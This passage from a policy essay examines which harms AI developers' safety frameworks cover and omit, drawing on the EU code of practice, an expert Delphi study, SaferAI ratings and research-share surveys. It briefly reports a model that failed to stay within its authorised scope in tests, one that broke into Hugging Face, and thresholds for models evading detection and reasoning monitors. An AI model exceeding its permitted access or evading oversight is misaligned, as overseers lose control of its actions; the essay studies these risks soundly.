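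That seems to conflict with the code, which requires tiers for all four specified risks and allows other criteria only for risks outside the four. OpenAI also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory and still defines them, so that label doesn't rule out having tiers. However, the public document is only a summary. The full framework, which the AI Office receives without redactions, could contain tiers for manipulation.

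OpenAI explains its approach by saying that measures such as monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing the model beforehand. This is plausible for influence operations, because a single political post looks much the same whether a voter or a foreign agency asked for it, and the campaign becomes visible only when OpenAI sees many accounts working together. It is less plausible for a model that persuades people one at a time over long conversations, a danger that the code mentions explicitly but OpenAI's shorter definition does not. Google DeepMind already tests for that kind of influence with human participants before release. According to CADE, the AI Office said at the taskforce meeting in July that analysis of real use can complement such tests.

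The law seems to have had more effect on OpenAI's treatment of loss of control than on its treatment of manipulation. The Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for deception, which the Preparedness Framework covers only in its research categories. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI was already studying this danger, so the legal requirement may have led it to set a threshold. On manipulation, where OpenAI had dropped its work on mass influence, the requirement has so far led only to a heading and a promise of further research.

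The EU's wider duty has had even less visible effect. OpenAI's public document contains no fifth category, although the code required it to consider mental health, discrimination, economic security and the environment. OpenAI may have considered them all and decided that none was a systemic risk, and may have explained this to the AI Office, but readers of the public summary can't tell. OpenAI also summarises California's threshold as more than 50 "fatalities", whereas the law counts serious injuries too. It gives the figure only as an example of severe harm, so the omission may not matter, but serious injuries are the part of the definition most relevant to harms that rarely kill.

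Legislators can evidently get a harm onto a developer's list by naming it, but they have less control over what the developer does next, particularly when it doubts that the harm can be tested for. The Commission now has the power to require tiers for manipulation. If it did, OpenAI would have to state how manipulative a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has not done this publicly since it removed persuasion from its framework.

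## Does a short list protect people better than a long one?

OpenAI's limited response on manipulation would not surprise people who favour short lists. A developer can quickly add a harm to its framework, but it needs years to build the tests, safeguards and team that could stop a release because of that harm. If it had to do this for every harm AI might cause, it might do none of it well.

The full case for a narrow scope makes five claims:

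- The tracked harms are the worst that AI could cause.
- Developers have to prevent these harms in advance, but can correct others after release.
- A threshold can bind a developer only if it refers to a capability that the developer can measure.
- Governments, not companies, should settle social questions such as the future of work.
- A long list spreads attention thinly and turns safety into form-filling.

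Anthropic relies mostly on the last claim. It wants to keep its policy "focused" rather than "expand it to address every obligation we face". It deals with laws that require more, such as California's SB 53, in separate documents. Anthropic can hold this position while believing that discrimination and dependence matter a great deal, as long as it also believes that this policy would work less well if it covered them.

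### Are the tracked harms the worst?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries compared 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

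The experts first estimated the chance of catastrophe if companies and governments added no new measures against AI's risks. They put it at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, the two highest estimates. These two risks roughly match what the frameworks track. The frameworks already existed, so the experts apparently thought the dangers would remain large in spite of them.

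The experts then assumed that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The table gives the results for the risks most relevant here.

| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 12% |
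| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 11% |
| AI that pursues its own goals | 125 | 9% |
| Discrimination | 100 | 5–10% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 111 | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues state that every risk kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe and that only five stayed above 10%. The ranges for discrimination and overreliance follow from these two statements.

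Defenders of a narrow scope can cite the drop of about nine or ten percentage points for the two leading risks as evidence that extra effort achieves most where the frameworks already concentrate. However, Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk that starts higher has further to fall. Critics can point out that environmental harm is level with weapons after the drop.

That tie depends heavily on the $100 billion threshold. Saeri and colleagues ranked such a loss alongside a million deaths, whereas OpenAI ranks hundreds of billions of dollars alongside thousands of deaths. Taking $200 billion and 2,000 deaths as the low end of OpenAI's definition:

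$100 billion ÷ 1,000,000 deaths = $100,000 per death

$200 billion ÷ 2,000 deaths = $100 million per death

Relative to deadly harms, purely financial harms reach the top of the Delphi scale far more easily than they meet OpenAI's definition, though neither group meant to put a price on a life. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, also told experts to rate a risk that could cause several types of harm at the highest level that applied, so financial damage alone could make a risk count as catastrophic. Climate damage from all data centres, roughly estimated at $76 billion a year in 2030, would at that rate pass $100 billion in about 16 months without any single disaster.

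The scale is also ambiguous. It describes a loss of $100 billion or more as "economic collapse", although $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's annual output. Experts could have given very different answers depending on whether they went by the number or the words.

The percentages also don't show how far past the threshold a catastrophe might go. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) cites estimates that Covid-19 killed 7–13 million people and reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion, which is 138 times the financial threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as Covid-19. Two risks can therefore have the same 12% chance of catastrophe even though one could do far more damage.

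All the figures have other limits. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the raters differed from risk to risk, and specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. The experts also aren't trained forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate predictions do. The researchers describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a range wide enough to include both 2% and 20%.

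In one question, all the experts chose the three risks from the whole list that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. Overreliance came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity.

The severity scale may explain part of that difference. It has separate columns for ten types of harm, including property damage and loss of privacy, but none for mental health. An expert who expected chatbots to make millions of people lonelier would have had to express this as deaths, money or violated rights. Saeri and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that people outside the field pick familiar dangers. The category also covers more than emotional dependence, including trusting AI too much in a medical emergency.

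The experts' written comments help explain the lower figure for discrimination. One expert expected biased systems to harm millions of people, but assigned a 70% probability to "substantial" harm, 30% to "severe" harm and none to catastrophe. This expert evidently thought discrimination could be widespread and serious without being in the same class as a pandemic.

On this evidence, developers have good reason to put weapons and cyberattacks first and some reason to rank discrimination and dependence lower, but less reason to assume economic and environmental harms are minor. The study also doesn't fully support the current lists, because the experts' definition of dangerous capabilities includes persuasion and manipulation, which OpenAI stopped tracking in its main framework.

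### Which harms can wait for a correction?

A developer may not need to prevent a slow harm in the same way as a fast one, even if the two are equally large. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky says that if-then commitments suit areas where prevention is feasible and an important part of managing the risk. He argues that harms that build up over many small incidents may be too hard to foresee, and that the best approach may be to notice them and react.

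Anthropic says it wrote its policy for risks that don't exist yet but could emerge quickly. If-then commitments make sense for such risks, but less so for discrimination, which already happens. A developer that finds its model rejecting qualified women can fix the model without waiting for it to cross a threshold.

But a developer can't correct copies of a model that it doesn't control. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the old version after the developer fixes the problem. If a company published the weights of a harmful companion model, it couldn't withdraw the model from every user the way OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

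Karnofsky accepts that open release changes how weapons risks should be weighed, since users can remove a model's safeguards. He adds that open models have large benefits, so a risk might justify restrictions on a company's own service without justifying a ban on publishing the weights. A defender of narrow scope could reasonably say the same about dependence, but would then be giving up the claim that the harm is easy to correct and arguing instead that it is worth accepting.

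Companies that keep their weights private still have to notice the harm, which is hard when it is less obvious than GPT-4o's flattery. The employment gap for young workers, for example, has built up over several years.

"Notice and react" can also be a serious commitment if a developer decides what to watch for, how often to check and what result would make it act. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance only partly meet this standard because they have no published pass mark. The difference between prevention and correction is a good reason to treat slow harms differently, but it doesn't justify making no commitment about them.

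### Does a threshold need a measurable capability?

A threshold that nobody can measure is easy to ignore, which is a reason to limit frameworks to capabilities with good tests. But even the tests for biological weapons are indirect, because the ideal experiment would be too dangerous to run. In that experiment, as Karnofsky describes it, researchers would give determined novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model.

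He suggests several substitutes. Volunteers could attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless organism. Or a human expert could play a future AI model and advise novices by text message, and researchers could turn the novices' questions into a quick test for real models. The cheapest option is to ask a model about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly probably can't replace an expert adviser, but a good result is much harder to interpret.

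Anthropic has now run into this difficulty. In February 2026, it reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models come out before such studies finish. It found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" in practice than it had expected.

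Even so, the thresholds changed what Anthropic did. When it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one, it applied the stronger safeguards, and it says the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous content. So a threshold can be useful without a decisive test if the developer applies the safeguards when in doubt.

Some harms are easier than others for developers to guard against while the evidence is uncertain. A filter for weapons requests affects few customers, and making a model less warm might hurt a developer's business only a little. Job losses are harder to guard against, because the only comparable precaution is to sell customers a less useful product.

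Anthropic's current policy also has thresholds that depend on more than a model's abilities. One applies to AI systems that organisations "highly" rely on and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, which depends partly on how people use them. Another concerns automated research, and Anthropic will consider it met in either of two situations:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
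- AI progress is going twice as fast as it otherwise would, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

To apply the second condition, Anthropic has to separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff or computing power. Economists face a similar problem when they try to separate AI's effect on junior hiring from the effects of education and remote work. Anthropic requires only a plausible explanation, not proof of the cause, before it acts. If that standard is good enough for AI research, uncertainty about causes can't by itself rule out a threshold for job losses.

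Anthropic knows more about its own laboratory than about other companies' hiring. Loose thresholds also leave more room for a developer to reach the answer it prefers, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as a good risk assessment. Adding four loosely defined harms might make the whole policy easier for developers to interpret in their own favor. Developers have nevertheless accepted this drawback for AI research because they consider the danger important enough.

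### Should companies leave social questions to governments?

Almost everyone agrees that a company shouldn't help a terrorist make a weapon. People disagree much more about how quickly firms should automate office work and whether adults should be free to treat a chatbot as a partner. Nobody elected the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic to decide such questions for hundreds of millions of users.

One of the Delphi experts took a related view of discrimination. This expert thought that companies using AI should carry more responsibility for bias than the developers of general-purpose models, because developers can't make their products safe for every use without making them less useful. The expert compared this to stabbings, arguing that if society blamed knife makers more than criminals, the makers would eventually sell only blunt knives.

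Most of the panel disagreed about the developers. On nearly all 24 risks, the typical responsibility rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5 out of 5, and governments, regulators and standards bodies also received high ratings. But Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mix of obligation, ability and influence over the outcome, so a high rating could mean that developers are able to do something about job losses, not that they have the right to decide how many are acceptable. Saeri and colleagues themselves place inequality and the concentration of power mainly within competition policy and labour protection, outside the work of developers' safety teams.

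If developers leave these questions to governments, governments may not answer them. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that government action on AI safety had been slow and that the political climate was hostile to regulation. The US government has also been retreating from enforcing rules on disparate impact. In the case of biological weapons, Anthropic wrote its own policy without waiting for regulation and hoped that laws would follow.

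Karnofsky recommended that companies first try out commitments voluntarily and learn which tests and safeguards were practical, which would give governments something to turn into law. He thought voluntary promises would not be enough in the long run, and that governments should regulate developers "more strictly than how they would regulate themselves".

Developers that leave social harms out of their voluntary frameworks, for governments to handle, may make it less likely that governments deal with them, at least in laws about frontier models. California, New York and Illinois now require frameworks for much the same dangers that developers had already chosen to cover. Legislators had no established thresholds for emotional dependence or job losses to copy.

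A developer also cannot avoid every social question by leaving it out of its framework. OpenAI has to decide how warm ChatGPT should be before it releases each model, whether or not its framework mentions warmth. If it wrote down the limit, legislators and the public could dispute it. The argument from democracy is more persuasive against a company that wants to limit how much its customers can automate, because the company would be taking a choice away from them.

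### Would a longer list dilute attention?

The best evidence for a short list is what thresholds have led companies to do. Anthropic says its policy led staff to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, several Anthropic teams, including security and red teaming (attacking the company's own systems to find weaknesses), had to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of meeting the standard for more dangerous models.

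Each threshold can require a lot of work. For automated research alone, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, attempt ambitious new forms of security, and train its own testers to find more jailbreaks than the outside testers it pays. At least one independent expert will review its progress reports. A company that took on ten such programmes at once might well finish fewer of them than if it had taken on only a few.

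More thresholds would also produce more false alarms. Suppose that each one had a 5% chance of delaying a harmless model, an invented figure, and that the errors were independent:

With 3 thresholds: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

With 10 thresholds: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A developer that had to delay two harmless models in every five would be tempted to loosen all its thresholds, including those for biological weapons. The calculation assumes that every threshold can stop a release, but a developer could respond to some of them in milder ways.

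Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people remained highly concerned about AI's current problems even after reading dramatic warnings. They ran three online experiments, varying how they presented AI's risks, to test whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, as critics often say. More than 10,000 people in the US and the UK took part, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities.

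According to a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to Hoes's dismissive language about extinction but accepts the result.

The experiments tested whether catastrophic risks crowd out everyday ones, but a developer's worry about a longer list is that everyday risks will crowd out catastrophic ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) come a little closer to that question in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for campaign groups, which have an interest in finding messages that mobilise people. If the finding is right, attention to everyday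 harms might increase public support for AI safety in general.

Neither study can show what happens to a company's budget. Someone answering a survey can worry about both bias and extinction without giving anything up, but a developer has to divide a fixed amount of money, computing power and management time before a launch date. The experiments also measured what people thought, not what anyone did months later when two projects needed the same engineers.

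Some harms need different specialists, so a company can hire psychologists to run trials on loneliness while its virologists keep writing questions about pathogens. Work on different harms is more likely to compete for computing power and for the attention of the few senior people who approve a release. At OpenAI, the same Safety Advisory Group reviews every tracked category, so a longer list would give it more reports to read in the same week.

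Experience with longer lists is mixed. OpenAI's legal framework treats manipulation much as one would expect from the form-filling argument, but it treats deception differently and sets tiers for it. Google DeepMind has also added thresholds for weapons and misalignment since it began to track manipulation. The longer list evidently did not stop it from extending its other work, although it might have done more with a shorter one.

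Karnofsky (2024) gives another reason to begin with only a few harms. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he suggests that companies may reduce risk fastest by releasing imperfect risk management early and improving it as they learn. A developer that waited until it had good tests for every harm might never publish anything.

This argument supports starting with a short list, but not keeping one. In September 2024, Karnofsky counted "what risks have been left out" among the "huge open questions" about if-then commitments, and encouraged outsiders to ask companies whether they planned to test for other risks. He also thought the practices might be mature enough for regulation in about two years. That time has passed, and under a method that relies on releasing early and improving later, a developer should by now be able to try a rough threshold for at least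 one of the omitted harms.

Developers are in the best position to test whether adding harms to their lists would weaken their work on the harms already listed. OpenAI and Anthropic know how many people and how much computing power they assign to each category, and could publish the figures from before and after a change to their lists.

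## Do commercial interests explain what is left out?

Some critics think that developers keep their lists of harms short because longer ones would cost them money. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, make this charge about what AI companies research and disclose. They say companies' reports on risk deal almost entirely with malicious use and ignore profit-driven uses that may do as much harm. They also argue that the companies best placed to study such harms have economic and reputational reasons to play them down.

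The frameworks seem to fit this description. The worry with biological weapons and cyberattacks is mainly about terrorists and criminals, and loss of control was mostly a worry about future systems when developers wrote their first frameworks. By contrast, dependence on chatbots and lost work come from ordinary use, much of it paid, and environmental damage comes from the industry's growth. The table gives a rough idea of what a developer might lose by limiting each harm.

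| Harm | Where it comes from | What limiting it could cost a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Attackers | Some customers in the life sciences, although they can apply for access |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers, and models acting without permission | Sales of security tools, and delays to new models |
| AI self-improvement | The developer's own research | Slower progress than its competitors |
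| Emotional dependence | Ordinary use | Time that people spend with the chatbot, and perhaps subscriptions |
| Discrimination | Biased models, and customers who rely on them | Little beyond testing and retraining |
| Job losses | Customers using the model as intended | Much of the product's value |
| Environmental costs | Data centres and their power supply | Slower or more expensive growth |

The commercial explanation fits job losses and environmental damage best. It fits discrimination poorly, because making a model fairer is unlikely to lose developers employers as customers. It also doesn't fit AI self-improvement, which developers have chosen to track even though it could force them to slow their own research.

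Fear of lawsuits might be a better explanation than lost sales for why the frameworks leave out discrimination. Strauss and colleagues point out that a company's detailed records can reveal bias or manipulative behaviour, which no company wants to advertise. A developer that published a bad result on bias might also give evidence to rejected job applicants' lawyers. But fear of lawsuits doesn't always stop a company from publishing. Two months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, it published its estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

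### Cause, benefit and error

The charge of convenient exclusion combines three claims:

- Commercial interests caused developers to choose the harms they track.
- The choice serves developers' commercial interests.
- The choice is wrong.

A list of harms can serve a company's interests even if the company had other reasons for writing it. The frameworks' designers were thinking largely of pandemics and similar disasters, and a list based on those will leave out most of what paying customers do. A company can also act from self-interest and misjudge it. If OpenAI left emotional dependence out of its framework to protect its revenue, the decision may prove expensive, since Oregon alone is suing for at least $2 billion.

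Even if developers made the choice for commercial reasons and benefit from it, the choice could still be right. Suppose a hospital decides not to screen every patient for a rare disease because screening is expensive. The decision may also be best for the patients, if most positive results would be false and would lead to needless surgery. Whether it is depends on the test and the disease. In the same way, the case for tracking dependence rests on how many people chatbots harm, whether those people can recover and whether a threshold would help, not on the developer's motive.

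A developer's commercial motive matters when outsiders have to take its word. OpenAI, for instance, never said which criterion persuasion failed, so readers must either rely on its judgement or reconstruct the argument. A financial interest in the answer is a good reason to rely on that judgement less. It strengthens the case for demanding that developers give their reasons, but it can't show which harms their frameworks should cover.

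### How to tell the explanations apart

If developers chose their categories on principle, they should have documented why they excluded other harms. They should also apply their criteria evenly and add harms to their lists as the evidence grows.

If developers were leaving out harms to protect revenue, we would expect the gaps to appear where limits would be most expensive, and developers to be vaguest about those gaps. We would also expect them to interpret their criteria strictly for harms that are expensive to limit and loosely for harms that are cheap to limit, and to add the expensive ones mainly when the law requires it.

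Strauss and colleagues suggest another possible cause, "x-risk" ideology, which gives priority to unlikely events that could end humanity and regards the model itself as the source of danger. If this belief shaped the frameworks, we would expect developers to stretch their criteria to include loss of control, even against their commercial interests. We would also expect people with no commercial stake to draw up similar lists of harms.

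These explanations can all be partly true. A company may find it easier to adopt a sincere belief about catastrophe if acting on that belief doesn't require changing its main products.

### Do developers explain their exclusions?

The best evidence on companies' documented reasons for excluding risks comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company clearly justifies and documents the risks it excludes.

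| Score for justified exclusions | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA, Cohere |
| 0% | Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Magic, Naver |

On this scale, 0% means the company does not mention the subject, 10% means the company barely acknowledges it, 25% means limited information, and 50% means decent information with important gaps.

A company can meet the criterion in two ways. The first is to cover everything on SaferAI's list (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control, including automated AI research) and divide loss of control into more specific dangers. The second is to justify each omission by citing scientific literature, the company's own published threat modelling or named outside experts. A company earns extra credit for naming dangers it might track later and the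 conditions they would have to meet.

That extra credit probably helps explain OpenAI's lead, since OpenAI publishes both its five tests and its research categories. But Stelling and colleagues found that neither OpenAI nor Meta explains why the categories it excludes fail its tests. Cohere, by contrast, says it leaves out some dangers, including nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, because studies of them often lack mature methods and clear threat models, but Stelling and colleagues still gave it only 10%.

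Google DeepMind's score is puzzling. Stelling and colleagues say elsewhere that Google DeepMind is the only company to cover all four areas on their list and that it subdivides loss of control, which should have satisfied their criterion. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

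The bigger limitation is that SaferAI's list omits discrimination, job losses, environmental costs and emotional dependence, so a company could score 100% without mentioning any of them. The scores therefore measure whether developers generally give reasons for what they leave out, but don't show whether they have good reasons for leaving out these four harms.

Most developers evidently don't give reasons for what they leave out, which counts against the idea that they chose their categories through a careful and documented process. It is much weaker evidence that they are hiding a commercial motive, because most of the frameworks lack detail on other subjects too, and the median score across all 65 criteria was only 18%. A company that says little about who makes its decisions or how much risk it will accept may simply have put too little effort into its framework to explain why it excluded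 manipulation. Stelling and colleagues also read only the published frameworks, so a company may have recorded better reasons internally.

### Have developers applied their criteria evenly?

OpenAI removed persuasion and added AI self-improvement in the same revision, although neither fully fits its criteria. Concern for revenue could explain the removal, since a persuasion rating one level higher would have blocked a release, but it does not explain the addition, since a high enough self-improvement rating can halt research OpenAI needs to keep up with its competitors. A belief that losing control of AI would be the worst outcome explains the addition better.

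Since then, Google has voluntarily added manipulation by hostile users, and Meta has voluntarily added large-scale fraud and loss of control. Google earns most of its money from advertising, which aims to influence people, but its threshold does not cover advertising because advertisers are not attackers. These choices support Strauss and colleagues' observation that companies look mainly for malice.

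Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, describe two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory review by an independent AI ethics committee. Cohere's covers harm in "ordinary, non-malicious use", including discriminatory outcomes. So a company that makes money from AI can still have a framework that covers harm its ordinary customers cause.

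These exceptions may not have been expensive, however. Cohere had the lowest overall score in SaferAI's study, at 8%, partly because its framework describes no risk thresholds. A company gives up little by naming a harm if it doesn't have to do anything specific when a model causes that harm. Cohere also sells mainly to businesses, which may want reassurance that its models won't expose them to discrimination claims.

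Emotional dependence is the clearest case in which the evidence has grown but the frameworks have not changed to match. OpenAI has responded to the trials and lawsuits outside its framework, and has not added dependence even to its research categories. Its response has probably helped users, but it is not what one would expect from a company that applies its published criteria and updates its lists as it learns more.

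OpenAI has also dropped a process that might have led to such additions. In its 2023 framework, it promised a dedicated workstream to find new categories of risk and called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues note that the current version has no equivalent. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for committing to look for unknown risks before release. Meta scored better on looking for them after release and promises to consider entirely new kinds of risk. Without a regular search, a new harm gets onto a list only if someone inside the company pushes for it or a law requires it, as when EU law required OpenAI to cover manipulation again.

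### When limits on tracked harms cost money

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are the best evidence against a commercial explanation. The company paused some of its training in August. In September, it announced that only a small group of testers would get access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Later that month, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

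Security companies would presumably have paid for the restricted features, and every delay gives competitors time to catch up. These decisions rule out the crudest version of the charge, that OpenAI tracks only the harms that are cheap to limit.

These cases don't rule out a commercial motive. OpenAI acted after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and stricter regulation. A company that cared only about profit might also have paused. The costs were also temporary, at least for GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

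The limits on Astra's hacking abilities were also narrow. OpenAI could refuse advanced hacking requests and still sell the same model for writing, programming and research. A limit on job losses would affect the work that most business customers want to buy. OpenAI has shown that it will accept some commercial losses to prevent a grave harm, but it has not shown that it would accept losses that large.

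Commercial pressure also seems to weaken protections against the harms that developers do track. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic loosened its security standard against insiders, without justifying the change, one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which required that standard. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a provision letting the company consider how much risk its model adds to that of competitors' models when deciding on a release. Stelling and colleagues caution that such changes may reflect what companies have learned. By contrast, they note, Anthropic published extensive reasoning when version 3 of its policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

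If competition weakens protections against every kind of harm, it can't by itself explain why developers track some harms and leave out others. It may still explain part of the difference, because competitive pressure is stronger where a limit would affect more of a company's sales.

### What do companies and universities study?

The frameworks could affect more than developers' own releases if researchers focus on whatever developers treat as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro argue that frameworks influence which tests people build, and that these tests influence which research gets funded and published.

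Strauss and colleagues compared companies with universities, which offers a way to separate commercial influence from the habits of the whole field. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies and six US universities, and searched the titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms. About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. The percentages below are their count for each subject divided by the total number of papers, after their adjustment for authors at several institutions.

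| Subject | Share of company papers | Share of university papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Companies gave accuracy twice as large a share of their papers as universities did, and misinformation about a third as large a share. This is what one would expect if they were following their interests, since customers notice errors and leave, whereas the victims of misinformation are often other people. But on behaviour, the subject closest to emotional dependence, the shares are almost equal:

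Companies: 6 ÷ 1,527 ≈ 0.4%

Universities: 16 ÷ 3,578 ≈ 0.4%

Universities don't sell chatbots, so a wish to protect sales can't directly explain why they also neglected the subject. Strauss and colleagues could reply that companies keep data on how people use their models to themselves, which leaves universities with little to study. That must account for some of the neglect, but Kirk and colleagues studied attachment with a freely available model and volunteers.

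The search terms make these numbers quite uncertain. The terms for behaviour included "addictive" and "persuasion", but also "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training scores it. They did not include "loneliness" or "companionship". Strauss and colleagues report that none of the papers they found covered addiction or relationships with chatbots, but the search could have missed papers that used other words.

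Strauss and colleagues also conclude that only academics now pay attention to research on ethics and bias. This is probably too strong, because their sample excludes system cards, where Anthropic has reported results on social stereotypes. Companies have also published more on dependence since the study's data end, including OpenAI's October 2025 estimates and Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations. Companies don't neglect safety research in general either, as it made up 16% of their papers and 12% of the universities'.

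### Does safety research leave people out?

Silva and Oduro examined a larger set of papers but did not separate company papers from university papers. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences, published from 2020 to 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook papers on AI ethics.

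Of the 2,182 safety papers, 246 (about 11%) mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them in passing, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

This result follows partly from how Silva and Oduro define safety. Their definition covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and they count most research on social bias in language models as ethics. They would therefore usually have classed a paper showing that a chatbot is biased against Black applicants as ethics before they counted how many safety papers mention race. They chose the definition to match the one behind developers' frameworks, and they acknowledge the problem.

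The 11% figure also depends on what counts as harm to people. A mention of catastrophic risk did not count on its own, so the other 89% could include papers about protecting people, such as one on preventing a pandemic.

Their most useful check, which does not depend on how the papers were sorted, found that only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others found that filters for toxic language, which developers use as a safety measure, disadvantage speakers of African American English, but their abstracts presented this as a matter of ethics. The check shows that safety and ethics researchers describe similar problems in different words, which may make it easier for a safety team to overlook the ethics research.

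Ethics papers grew from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers. These figures don't show that safety research has displaced the study of discrimination.

The study provides little evidence that the frameworks steer research towards the dangers they track. Only 28 of the safety papers had deception, dangerous capabilities, control or biological risk as their main subject:

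14 on deception + 11 on dangerous capabilities + 2 on control + 1 on biological risk = 28

That is 1.3% of the total. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers were about how models work internally, how to attack them to find weaknesses, or how to train them to behave as intended. Some of this work could help prevent both a cyberattack and a biased decision. Better-behaved models are also easier to sell, so commercial interests may influence safety research even when it has little to do with the frameworks' categories.

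Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports. Developers publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities in system cards, so the 28 papers understate how much of this work exists. But the share of conference safety papers that mention harm to people did not fall after the first frameworks appeared in 2023, as it should have if the frameworks had drawn researchers away from the subject. It was 10.6% in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025. The earlier period contains only about 160 safety papers, so a small change could have gone unnoticed.

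### The influence of beliefs about extinction

Silva and Oduro trace the narrow definition of safety to the movement's intellectual roots more than to revenue. Gebru and Torres connect those roots to eugenics and to a belief that preventing human extinction outweighs almost everything else. On this account, whether a harm counts as a catastrophe or as mere bias depends on who suffers it, not on how severe it is.

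Developers could have arrived at much the same list of harms without thinking about their revenue, since people who don't work for them also emphasize extinction. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that other problems would cease to matter once everyone was dead. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models, called the possibility that AI replaces humanity "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". The specialists in Saeri and colleagues' study also put dangerous capabilities and weapons ahead of discrimination, although they focused on harm by 2030, not extinction.

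The claim about whose harm counts is harder to support. An engineered pandemic would kill people of every race, and someone can fear it without holding any of the views that Gebru and Torres criticise. As with commercial motives, the origins of a belief don't show whether it is true. Silva and Oduro argue more convincingly that a group's experience affects what it recognises as a catastrophe. Developers write their frameworks internally, and people who have never been turned down for a job because of their name may recognise a pandemic as a catastrophe more easily than thousands of unfair rejections.

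Developers who believe extinction matters most have a reason to track loss of control and biological weapons first, but that is a weak reason to leave emotional dependence off a list of subjects for further research, since studying it would do little to make extinction more likely. Commercial interests might explain the omission, but so might a habit of treating such harms as another team's responsibility. A developer could help outsiders tell which explanation is right by publishing its reasons for rejecting each harm it considered. Doing so would have almost no downside for the developer unless those reasons were embarrassing.

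## How could the frameworks be widened, and at what cost?

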